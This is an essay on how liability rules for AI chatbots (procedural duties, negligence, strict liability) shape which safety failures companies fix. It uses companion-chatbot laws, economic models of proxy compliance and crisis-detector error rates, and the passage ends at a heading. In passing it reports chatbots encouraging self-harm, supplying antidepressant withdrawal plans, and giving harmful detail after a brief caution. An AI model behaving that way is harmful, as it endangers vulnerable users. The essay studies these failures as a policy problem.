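# How liability design shapes which AI failures companies choose to fix

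## What liability rules ask of companies that run AI systems

Liability rules are laws that make a company answer for harm by paying money or changing how it operates. For companies that run AI systems, these rules are the general law of accidents, which is very old, and statutes about chatbots, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The rules differ in what triggers a penalty, what someone has to prove, how large the penalty is and who brings the case. These choices make up a rule's *liability design* and affect which failures a company has reason to fix.

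One of the new rules took effect in New York in November 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems built or used for a social or emotional relationship over many conversations. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a company may offer such a chatbot only if it has a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral, which is a message directing the user to a helpline or similar service.

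An operator could do this in a day: an engineer writes a list of phrases, and the software shows the helpline number whenever a message contains one of them. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company, adopted something close to this before any state required it. Futurism, a technology news site, quoted the company on a pop-up that appears when a user types "certain phrases" about self-harm or suicide.

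The other way, retraining the model, takes months. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, who wrote ideal answers to distressed users and rated the answers the company's models gave. OpenAI then retrained its model and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. The share of replies that met the company's written standard rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later work on danger that builds up over many messages or across separate chats. A word list would miss most of these cases because each request looks ordinary by itself.

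Both operators can argue that they comply with New York's rule, because it requires "reasonable efforts" without setting an accuracy figure. A court might hold that "addressing" suicidal thoughts requires more than providing a phone number, but unless one does, the word list is the cheaper option.

### The parts of a penalty rule

A state can step in before a company acts, after it acts, or only once someone has come to harm. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, illustrates a penalty on the act itself with the example of authorities fining a hotel for lacking sprinklers, even if there has been no fire. New York's chatbot rule is similar because an operator without a protocol breaks the law even if no user ever mentions suicide. A *procedural duty* is a legal duty to have or do a stated thing, whatever the results. *Outcome liability* arises because harm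 occurred, as when parents sue over a chatbot that encouraged their child to self-harm.

Shavell's case for waiting until harm occurs is that officials may lack the information to set the right penalty earlier. For example, they will struggle to set the right fine for leaving a live wire exposed if they do not know how dangerous it is, whereas an injury is evidence of the danger. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applies this argument to chatbots, reasoning that developers probably know better than regulators which precautions exist and what they cost, which favours liability for harm. If a law instead requires chatbots to show a helpline number, a developer who knows of a better precaution gains nothing under that law by adding it.

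Outcome liability has two main forms, which differ in what the injured person must prove. Under *negligence*, they must prove that the company caused the injury by failing to take reasonable care. An article in the legal publication Lawfare explains that a company owes this care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. If a chatbot urges a depressed user to self-harm, the family might prove that the developer skipped tests a careful developer would have run. Under *strict liability*, the developer's care makes no difference. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour whose dog slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour must pay, however good the fence was. Similarly, the chatbot user's family would only have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury.

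Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is, for now, the only kind of tort liability (civil liability for wrongful injury) that clearly applies to AI developers. A family whose child died after a chatbot encouraged suicide can probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury, Ramakrishnan argues, but the search costs money, which lowers settlements and may deter some families from suing. Negligence law also gives little protection against purely emotional injury, so a developer whose chatbot holds sexualised conversations with a child may owe nothing for the distress. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence as one of two faults in current law and proposes strict liability as the remedy.

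A procedural duty is far easier to enforce because the attorney general can show that the notice or protocol is missing without having to prove that its absence injured anyone.

A penalty's deterrent effect depends on both its size and the chance of paying it. Under the textbook formula given by FindLaw, a legal reference site, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the right fine is $4,000, because the offender then expects to pay $1,000 on average. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, sets a maximum of $15,000 a day instead of using this formula. That comes to about $5.5 million over a full year, whether the missing protocol contributes to no deaths or to several.

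Penalties imposed only after harm may fail to deter a company that cannot pay them. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings a person a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so society is better off without the act. If the penalty comes only after harm, it deters nobody with assets under 500, because their expected loss is less than 50. A penalty of 100 that is certain to follow the act deters anyone with assets of at least 50. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay the damages *judgment-proof*. A small chatbot start-up facing a claim over a death could easily be judgment-proof, and a procedural duty may deter such companies where outcome liability would not.

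Finally, the laws differ in who can enforce them. In New York, only the attorney general can bring a case under the chatbot statute. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) instead contains a *private right of action*, which lets injured individuals sue without waiting for a public authority. A user injured by a violation can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Shavell's test for choosing between public and private enforcement is who holds the information. Victims usually know who hurt them, which favours private suits. But they may not know about a missing safeguard, because a user who never saw a helpline notice may not realise that the law required one. California's rule also combines duty-based and harm-based liability, since the claimant needs both a breach of a stated duty and an injury that resulted from it.

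### Visible safeguards and substantive safety

A *visible safeguard* is a measure that an outsider can confirm at a glance or from a document: a notice, a filter, a published protocol. *Substantive safety* is how well the system avoids harm across the situations that users bring to it. Testers for the Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) found this difference when they talked to chatbot characters about psychiatric medication. The characters at first discouraged the tester from stopping abruptly, so they would have passed a one-question test. Later in the conversation, two of them supported coming off antidepressants under the chatbot's supervision and supplied personalised plans for doing so.

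Substantive safety is also harder to agree on. When OpenAI had clinicians judge its models' replies, any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. An enforcer who wanted to punish bad replies would have to prove in court that they were bad, which helps explain why legislators prefer duties they can check. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) reports that California's drafters initially sought outside audits of chatbot operators, but the requirement was removed before the bill became law. Self-reporting replaced it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. New York has since taken the opposite approach. In October 2026, its governor signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for users under 18, including flattery. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes a policy analyst who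 doubts that anyone can tell "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Visible safeguards can still be useful, and companies often introduce them alongside changes to the model itself. OpenAI widened access to crisis hotlines in the same update that retrained its model, and the retraining included teaching the model to refer people to helplines. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reported that Character.AI announced a helpline pop-up alongside a separate model for teenagers. A helpline number may also save a life even if the model does nothing to help. The *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* from the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, calls for hard-coded safety protocols and wants every warning sign to lead to a crisis line or a trained human. This is a recommendation rather than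 a measure of lives saved, but it comes from people who work on suicide prevention and is reason enough to take such notices seriously.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

A testable worry is that when a penalty depends on a duty outsiders can check, companies add the visible safeguard that satisfies the duty and do less for substantive safety than they would if the penalty depended on results. *Proxy compliance* is meeting the observable requirement while doing less to reduce harm than would be best for society. Economists have formal models of why effort shifts towards whatever someone measures. Sarel adds a legal reason: a company whose liability for harm is tied to its regulatory duties may over-comply with the regulation simply to stay out of court.

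The strong version of the claim is that the duty pulls staff and money away from work on the system's behaviour, leaving that behaviour worse than it would have been without the law. The weak version is that the duty produces the notice and changes little else. Both predict that visible safeguards will spread soon after a law takes effect, while behaviour will lag behind in situations no one checks, such as the third hour of a conversation that contains no alarming phrase. The hypothesis would be wrong if behaviour in those situations improved as much as it does at companies that mainly fear lawsuits over harm. Those companies are an imperfect benchmark, though, because Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

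A rival explanation is that checkable duties set a useful minimum. Without a required helpline notice, users would realistically get nothing, and companies that would have improved their models anyway still do so. Evidence from before the state laws gives this some support. When Futurism reporters tested suicide-themed characters on Character.AI, the promised pop-up rarely appeared, even after they had explicitly and urgently declared suicidal intent. A daily fine might have led the company to fix this. If this explanation is right, referrals should become more reliable after a law takes effect, and nothing else should get worse.

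The same test could also show that companies ignore even the duty that can be checked. Character.AI promised its pop-up voluntarily, so the pop-up's failure is not evidence that the company broke the law. But if notices are still missing where a statute requires them, the problem is weak enforcement, and a better trigger would not help much.

Companies may also withdraw the service from the users most likely to come to harm. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end chats for under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported that the company attributed the decision at least partly to scrutiny from regulators, but it also faced several lawsuits over young users, so it is unclear which kind of pressure led to the decision. That same month, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from minors unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging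 self-harm. He feared that the bill would unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these chatbots.

Withdrawal can look like success because harm on the platform falls when vulnerable users leave, even if they fare worse afterwards. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* (2025), a bioethics professor at Berkeley warned that teenagers cut off too quickly from an AI companion might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. The Future of Privacy Forum cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adult users credited a companion chatbot with temporarily halting suicidal thoughts.

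### Where to look for an answer

Three bodies of evidence can help test these explanations. Germany's NetzDG, a 2017 law, threatened large social networks with fines over their handling of illegal posts. Its effects can show whether companies under such a threat get better at judging content or simply delete more of it, including lawful posts. European cookie consent can show whether a visible measure matches the conduct behind it, because researchers can record both a website's banner and any tracking after a visitor refuses. The US state laws on companion chatbots allow a direct test of the hypothesis on AI systems, though so far only over a short period. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve states require crisis detection and referral, but by September 2026 only the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were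 in effect.

NetzDG and the cookie rules predate today's AI systems and govern things that are simpler to inspect. An inspector can see whether a post is still online or whether a website sets a tracking cookie. A chatbot's reply depends on everything the user has typed before it, so an outside check on one reply reveals less about the next. If companies put appearance ahead of substance with posts and cookies, they are probably more tempted to do so with chatbots. Evidence that they didn't would offer only limited reassurance about how they will handle chatbots.

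## How companies divide effort between checked and unchecked safety work

A company that has to maintain a helpline notice might do less work on its chatbot's behaviour, the same amount, or more. Economists have studied this kind of choice in employees. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect whatever it left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. They thought a flat salary would do less damage.

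In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and pay rises with the measured results. A larger bonus for a measured task makes the worker do more of it, and less of the other tasks if the extra effort makes them more tiring or leaves less time for them. The employer can't offer a bonus for work that nobody can measure, but can protect that work by shrinking the bonus for the measured task.

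Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how careful or helpful the builder is. The proof assumes that every hour the builder spends on speed is taken from care, and that a job done without any care is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the builder put all effort into speed, so the homeowner does better with a fixed fee. The proof also relies on builders enjoying work up to a point, so that they do some careful work without extra pay.

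Chatbot regulation has a similar structure, with the state as the employer and the company as the worker. A fine for lacking a helpline notice acts like a bonus for the measured task. Companies do some unmeasured safety work even when no law requires it, because harmful chatbots lose customers and attract lawsuits. The comparison is imperfect because a company, unlike a teacher with limited hours, can hire more people when its duties grow.

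### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has estimated them for a real company. Suppose a chatbot company puts effort *v* into visible safeguards and effort *w* into substantive safety, at a total cost of

v²/2 + w²/2 + gvw.

The squared terms mean that each further unit of effort costs more than the last. The number *g* describes how the tasks affect each other. If *g* is above 0, work on one makes the other more expensive, as it would if the same few engineers did both. The company saves *a* for each unit of visible effort, mainly in fines avoided, and *b* for each unit of substantive effort, mainly in lawsuits and lost customers avoided. It adds effort to each task until the next unit would cost as much as it saves. That happens when v + gw = a and w + gv = b, which gives

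v = (a − gb)/(1 − g²) and w = (b − ga)/(1 − g²).

With *g* = 0.5 and *a* = *b* = 0.5, the company chooses 0.33 units each of visible and substantive effort. If a new fine raises *a* to 0.8, visible effort rises to 0.73 and substantive effort falls to 0.13. Suppose a unit of visible effort avoids 0.2 units of harm and a unit of substantive effort avoids 0.8. The harm avoided then falls from 0.33 to 0.25, so users are less safe even though the company's spending on safety has almost doubled, from 0.17 to 0.33.

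The result depends heavily on *g*. This table shows the effect of the same fine at four values:

| g | Substantive effort, before and after the fine | Harm avoided, before and after the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33, then 0.13 | 0.33, then 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.40, then 0.32 | 0.40, then 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50, then 0.50 | 0.50, then 0.56 |
| −0.5 | 1.00, then 1.20 | 1.00, then 1.24 |

When *g* is 0, the tasks don't interfere, so the fine adds visible safeguards without reducing substantive effort. When *g* is below 0, the tasks help each other, and the fine increases both. This could happen if engineers train the model on conversations that a filter catches. With these numbers, the fine does net harm only if *g* is above 0.25, which is the harm a unit of visible effort prevents divided by the harm a unit of substantive effort prevents. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the ideal bonus turns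 negative at the same point.

How a company divides its effort depends on whether the tasks share costs. A helpline notice may protect users better when the model also behaves well, but this doesn't affect the company's choice because it makes neither one cheaper to build.

A legal duty also differs from a bonus in that the company usually gains nothing by exceeding it. If the law requires v = 0.4 when g = 0.5, the company does exactly that, and its substantive effort falls only from 0.33 to 0.30. A notice that takes an engineer a day to build would therefore displace very little substantive effort. The strong version of the hypothesis, in which the duty makes the system's behaviour worse, is more plausible for visible duties that take a lot of work, such as detailed paperwork that staff must keep up to date.

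Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting the jobs, so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the tasks that are hard to measure, with weak ones. A chatbot company could do this by giving legal compliance its own team and budget, so that a new duty doesn't take engineers away from work on the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks can't be separated, such as producing quickly and producing well. Crisis referral may be like this, because the engineers who understand how the model handles distress are also the obvious people to decide when the referral notice should appear.

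### Whether the two kinds of work compete

Nobody has measured *g* in an AI company, but people who work in these companies have described how they handle such duties. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) reports on a 90-minute workshop at an AI start-up. Eight staff, seven of them engineers or developers, worked out how to meet 14 requirements from the EU's AI Act and placed their plans on a grid by impact and effort. In a survey afterwards, seven of the eight agreed that such requirements compete with product quality for limited time and resources. That suggests *g* is above 0 for this company's duties in general.

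Complying with at least one of the Act's requirements probably made other useful work easier for the team. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the team already wanted logs to trace errors that customers reported, so one tool served both purposes. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI took almost no extra effort because the product already did so, and staff only had to document this. By contrast, the team rated technical documentation and formal risk management low on impact and high on effort. Developers described the benefits of documentation beyond compliance as "negligible".

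According to Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, staff took a requirement seriously if it helped users or helped them do their own jobs, and saw it as box-ticking if it mainly helped auditors. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, since an outsider can check a log or an AI disclosure about as easily as a risk-management document. Engineers may well build a helpline notice with care because they can see whom it helps, but they are likely to show less interest in a written protocol describing the notice.

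This evidence is thin, though. The start-up has about ten people in development and related roles, held two relevant certifications, and prepared for the Act voluntarily, since its products don't count as high-risk. Jarvers is also its AI governance officer, so colleagues may have been kinder about the exercise than they would have been to an outsider. The study recorded what staff thought of the requirements and followed some of the work for eight weeks, but did not test whether the product became safer.

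*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on fairness, transparency, safety and similar goals in AI companies. More than 120 of these studies report that companies give such work a lower priority than other AI development. Product teams often set deadlines that leave time only for superficial checks, and staff worry that their work is turning into a "check-the-box" exercise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding the metrics, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

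The review also covers industries where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply, such as finance and healthcare. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely gave it systematic support or staff with the right expertise. This fits the weak version of the hypothesis, in which companies add the required item and change little else.

But regulation also brings in funding. Practitioners told researchers that they cite legal risk to persuade managers to fund their work, and Deng and colleagues found that companies sometimes hire staff and write policies in anticipation of a law. Privacy ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and the reviewers connect this to the strength of privacy regulation. If a new duty leads a company to hire a safety team, and that team also improves the model, the duty helps both checked and unchecked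 work.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments. Few looked specifically at generative AI, the kind that powers chatbots, but the review includes reports that existing tools are poor at detecting emotional manipulation and other harms in conversational systems, and that practitioners want ways to evaluate whole dialogues. If these reports are right, the measurement problem exists inside companies too. A manager who can't tell whether the chatbot has become safer will find it hard to reward engineers for making it safer, and may reward them for finishing the notice instead.

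### How a company can meet the standard and still do too little

A company may neglect substantive safety even if visible safety work takes no resources away from it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models an AI vendor that sells to a deployer, an organisation that builds the system into its own work. The vendor first chooses how much *mitigation* to do, which reduces the chance of harm, and how *auditable* to make the system, which helps outsiders find out what went wrong. The deployer sees these choices, then decides whether to buy the system and how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs, a regulator can penalise the vendor only with usable evidence.

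The vendor's expected penalty is

λF × (θ − e) × (p + Δ).

Here λF is the scale of the penalty, θ is the initial risk of harm and *e* is mitigation, so θ − *e* is the remaining risk. The term *p* is the chance of getting evidence from the vendor's records and the deployer's monitoring, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent audits, which the vendor can't block.

The deployer will buy only if auditability reaches a level set by a procurement rule or a certification scheme. The vendor meets that level but has no reason to exceed it, because extra auditability costs money and makes a penalty more likely. Better records lead the deployer to monitor a little less, but not by enough to cancel the added risk of a penalty.

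Mitigation is worthwhile to the vendor only to the extent that it reduces expected penalties. If evidence emerges a fifth of the time, the vendor expects to pay for about a fifth of the harm it causes, so it stops mitigating far too early. Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for the combination of too little mitigation and only the required level of auditability.

They illustrate the model with an initial risk of 0.6, in which the best outcome for society is to remove all of it. The three settings differ in how hard it is for the deployer to change vendors and in whether there are independent audits:

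| Setting | Switching cost | Independent audit | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no audit | 9 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Easier switching only | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Easier switching and audit | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

Switching matters because the deployer benefits from evidence only if it can act on it, for example by threatening to leave. With a switching cost of 9, the deployer keeps a tenth of its power to recover losses, so it barely monitors. Lowering the cost to 1 raises that share to half, monitoring increases, and expected harm falls by about 27%. Audits have a much larger effect. In this example, an audit term of 0.42 would be enough to eliminate the harm at any switching cost, so the combined setting would do just as well without easier switching.

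Burnat and Davidson separately analyse outcome-linked liability, which none of the three settings includes. It makes the vendor pay when harm occurs, even if neither the vendor's records nor the deployer's monitoring produces evidence. The vendor can then avoid paying only through mitigation, not by keeping poor records. Their equations imply that making the vendor bear an extra 42% of the harm would raise mitigation to 0.60 even with high lock-in and no audits.

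This conclusion partly follows from Burnat and Davidson's assumption that liability for harm needs no separate evidence. A family suing over a death has to show what the chatbot said and that it contributed, and the company may hold the best records. Burnat and Davidson call their version of liability a stylised benchmark and point out that even the EU's revised rules on defective products, which don't require proof of fault, make claimants prove a defect, damage and causation. Real liability is weaker still because fault is hard to prove and some defendants are insolvent.

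The model also leaves out competition and reputation, because it has only one vendor and one period. It assumes that everyone knows the risk in advance. Burnat and Davidson chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data, so the table shows the direction of each effect but gives little indication of its size in practice.

The model must be applied to companion chatbots with care, because its visible variable is auditability, not a filter or a notice. In the model, a stricter auditability requirement increases mitigation because it makes evidence easier to find. Requiring a more prominent helpline notice would not have this effect, though the notice might prevent some harm directly. The model is therefore a better guide to duties to keep logs or report incidents than to duties to display notices. It also treats the costs of auditability and mitigation as separate, which is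 the g = 0 case in the worked example. It can explain why a company meets the standard and still does too little, as the weak version of the hypothesis predicts, but not why a duty would make behaviour worse.

Companion chatbots also usually have no deployer between the developer and the user. The customer is a person, perhaps a lonely teenager, who can't do an audit. The closest case in the model is the one with no monitoring, where mitigation falls to 0.18 in the example.

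Competition might make up for some of this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The firms bear the cost of accidents, and competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because other firms keep part of the benefit.

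In Tsoy's model, a required minimum level of safety increases investment, although a strict minimum cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. This looks more encouraging than the multitask result, but the minimum applies to safety itself, so the regulator has to be able to measure safety. Tsoy also describes an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues in which weak safety regulation backfires. That model makes different assumptions about costs and has no competition between firms. Whether a minimum standard helps therefore depends on assumptions that nobody has tested on chatbot companies.

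### When courts accept what companies build

In economic models, the law is fixed and companies respond to it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies' responses can change what the law means in practice. *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (Edelman, 1990) examined personnel practices at 52 US organisations after the civil rights laws of the 1960s. She found that these laws made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate, which encouraged employers to adopt formal procedures for fair treatment.

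Such procedures can become *symbolic compliance*, meaning structures that satisfy legal expectations without much change in what the organisation does. When a law is vague, companies don't know what it requires, so they create policies, offices and complaint procedures that look like a reasonable response. Other companies copy them. Judges also need some way to decide what compliance means, and eventually they start to treat these structures as evidence that a company obeyed the law. This can happen even when the people running a complaints office sincerely believe in it.

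*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures over that period, most often when the employee had little power or when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation that nobody could observe directly. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such structures without examining whether they worked.

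These findings are correlational, and judges may have deferred more readily in cases that employees would have lost anyway. The two studies also use the same data, so they don't independently confirm each other. Court opinions also leave out settled disputes, which may have been those where the employer's structures were least convincing.

If courts treated chatbot companies in the same way, the companies could shape the meaning of New York's vague requirement of "reasonable efforts." If most of them adopted a word list and a helpline notice, a judge might compare one company with the others and conclude that it had acted reasonably. The same protocol might then help the company defend a negligence claim over a user's death.

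In the worked example, this means substantive effort saves the company less, because the protocol already offers some protection from lawsuits. If *b* falls from 0.5 to 0.4 while *a* stays at 0.8, substantive effort drops to zero and the harm avoided falls to 0.16. This is also a problem for Burnat and Davidson's case for outcome-linked liability, because liability for harm keeps its advantage over procedural duties only if courts don't accept the procedure as a defence.

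Courts may be less deferential in chatbot cases than in discrimination cases, because there is usually a transcript. A discrimination case often depends on why a manager made a decision, which nobody can see. A jury that reads a chatbot encouraging a teenager's suicidal thoughts is unlikely to find the company's written protocol very reassuring. Deference seems more likely where the dispute concerns the system's general behaviour across millions of conversations, which is harder to show in court.

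Deng and colleagues think that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI companies, which have been adding review committees, specialist roles and documentation. They cite Edelman's work on personnel departments and Waldman's later research, which found a similar pattern in privacy. It is too early to say whether they are right, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a new committee has the power to stop a product launch.

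### Data that could separate these accounts

The accounts imply different outcomes after a visible duty takes effect, so better data could help distinguish them. The most useful data would come from testing the same chatbots repeatedly, starting before the law applies, in situations the law doesn't check, such as long conversations without any alarming phrases.

If the multitask account is right, behaviour in these conversations should get worse, or at least improve more slowly than at similar companies without the duty. The effect should be largest where the duty is expensive and the same engineers do both checked and unchecked work, which probably means small companies. Staff records should show people moving from model training to compliance. If the effect is just as large at companies with separate teams, competition for staff can't explain it.

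In Burnat and Davidson's model, behaviour should stay poor until independent testing or liability for harm gives the company a reason to improve it. The model gives no reason to expect behaviour to get worse. Burnat and Davidson propose measuring the gap between the performance a vendor reports and what outsiders find when they repeat the tests. This gap should narrow once outsiders gain access. They also list measures of mitigation, such as the number of safety engineers and the fixes a company makes after an incident.

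If compliance is symbolic, protocols should spread even to companies that no statute covers, because managers want to look responsible. Researchers could test this with Edelman's method, which uses the date each organisation adopted a practice to estimate what made adoption more likely. They could also read court opinions on chatbots as they appear and record whether judges ask how well a protocol works or only whether the company has one. If judges start asking only whether a protocol exists, substantive work should then decline at companies that had relied on that work to defend themselves.

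The rival view is that checkable duties set a useful minimum. That view would be hard to distinguish from the g = 0 case in the worked example, and the effect on users would be the same.

Comparing states may not reveal much, even though their laws take effect at different times. A company that serves the whole country will often run the same model everywhere, so users in a state without a law may get the same chatbot as users in New York. Comparing products that a law covers with similar ones that it exempts would work better. Even then, newer models may behave better for reasons unrelated to the law, and legislators tend to regulate the products that already worry them. Burnat and Davidson similarly warn that differences in underlying risk could distort simple comparisons between sectors.

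Staffing and budget records would be the most direct evidence of whether visible duties divert effort, but companies rarely share them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos could observe a team at work only because one of them was an employee.

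## What keyword filters, classifiers and model training each do

A chatbot company can place safeguards at several points between a user's message and the reply. The software might compare the message with a list of phrases, score it with a classifier, check the model's reply and display a helpline notice. Training shapes the reply itself. Products combine these safeguards differently.

A chatbot can miss indirect crisis signals even if it recognises direct ones. *TherapyProbe* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots in simulated conversations, gives the example of a user who writes, "I wonder if anyone would notice if I disappeared."

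### One message through the layers

The word list is the simplest and cheapest layer. The software looks for phrases such as "want to die" and does nothing if it finds none. An outsider can check the list by typing in a few dozen phrases. It misses any wording that nobody thought to include, such as new slang or a message in Spanish. In role-play, the software reacts to a death scene written for a story but misses a user's real plans when they are described through a character who avoids the listed phrases.

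A classifier is a model that estimates how likely a message is to belong to a category, such as suicidal intent. The company chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any message that scores above it. It can catch wording that isn't on a keyword list, so it might flag the message about disappearing. But a score based on one message leaves out everything the user wrote earlier, and a classifier trained on English messages may do worse in other languages.

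Classifiers cost more than word lists because someone has to gather and label examples, though companies can also use a ready-made classifier. An outsider can test a classifier by sending hundreds of labelled messages, if the product visibly reacts when it flags one. Users might not notice some reactions, such as a switch to a different model. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun routing conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company says apply safety guidelines more consistently.

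The model then writes a reply, normally using the earlier conversation as well as the new message. If the user mentioned feeling like a burden an hour ago, that remark can help the model detect the danger. A good reply would ask directly whether the user is thinking about suicide. Training a model to do this reliably takes months and many clinicians, as OpenAI's retraining showed. To check whether the training worked, an outsider needs whole conversations and a way to judge them. Replies to the same message can also vary, so one good answer is weak evidence that the training worked.

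An output check can block a harmful reply before the user sees it. Building one takes the same kind of labelled examples as a classifier for users' messages. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes such a check, with stronger protections for minors and for people who aren't logged in. The company admitted that some content had got through, usually because the classifier rated it as less severe than it was. An output check also helps little when the problem is what the reply leaves out. For example, a cheerful answer that doesn't address a user's hint about disappearing contains nothing to block. Outsiders can barely test this layer because they can't see the replies it stopped.

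Finally, the product may show a helpline notice. This takes little work beyond keeping the phone numbers correct for each country, and anyone can see whether the notice appears. But it usually appears only when an earlier layer flags a message, so the message about disappearing may not trigger it.

One layer can work while another fails. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) found that some models opened with a brief caution or a suggestion to contact a professional, then gave harmful detail. A test that checked only for a referral would count this as a success. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring referrals separately from harmful behaviour. Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, provided crisis resources when users signalled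 suicidal thoughts. The nonprofit still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support.

Anthropic also publishes a protocol describing its internal procedures for safety concerns raised by users or other third parties. Assessing how well those procedures work would require access to the cases.

### Why most alarms are false

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In a service with 1,000,000 weekly users, that would be 1,500 people. Suppose a detector flags 80% of the people at risk (its *sensitivity*) and correctly ignores 99% of everyone else (its *specificity*). Both figures are assumptions and don't describe a real product.

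The detector flags 1,200 of the 1,500 people at risk and misses 300. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. Only about 11% of its 11,185 flags are right, because people at risk are so rare that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more flags. The table compares this detector with three others:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | At-risk users flagged | At-risk users missed | Other users flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
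|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 1,200 | 300 | 9,985 | 11,185 | 11% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 900 | 600 | 999 | 1,899 | 47% |
| 95% | 97% | 1,425 | 75 | 29,955 | 31,380 | 5% |
| 40% | 98.94% | 600 | 900 | 10,584 | 11,184 | 5% |

The detectors with 80% and 40% sensitivity produce almost the same number of flags, but the one with 40% misses three times as many people at risk. A regulator who received only the total couldn't tell them apart. A rising total could mean that more users are in danger or that the company lowered its threshold. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), three language models screened the same 3,000 items for crises and flagged 10.7%, 12.0% and 16.2% of them. A company could therefore raise its count by about half just by switching models. Referral counts have the same weakness, and they also don't show whether the rest of the reply was safe.

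To learn how many people a detector misses, someone has to check conversations it didn't flag. In the original example, about one in 3,300 unflagged users is at risk. An auditor who read the conversations of 1,000 of these users, chosen at random, would probably find nobody at risk, so measuring misses takes much more work than measuring flags.

False alarms add up if the detector checks each message separately. With 99% specificity per message, a user who sends 50 harmless messages in a week has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster among users who write about dark subjects, so fewer people would be falsely flagged.

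Whether an 11% success rate is acceptable depends on what happens when someone is flagged. Showing a helpline number to 9,985 people who don't need it is a minor nuisance, but sending the police to their homes would be a serious harm. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, to respect users' privacy.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain because it is based only on explicit indicators, and OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates significantly. If the true share were twice as high, about 19% of the example detector's flags would be correct.

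### Tests on single messages

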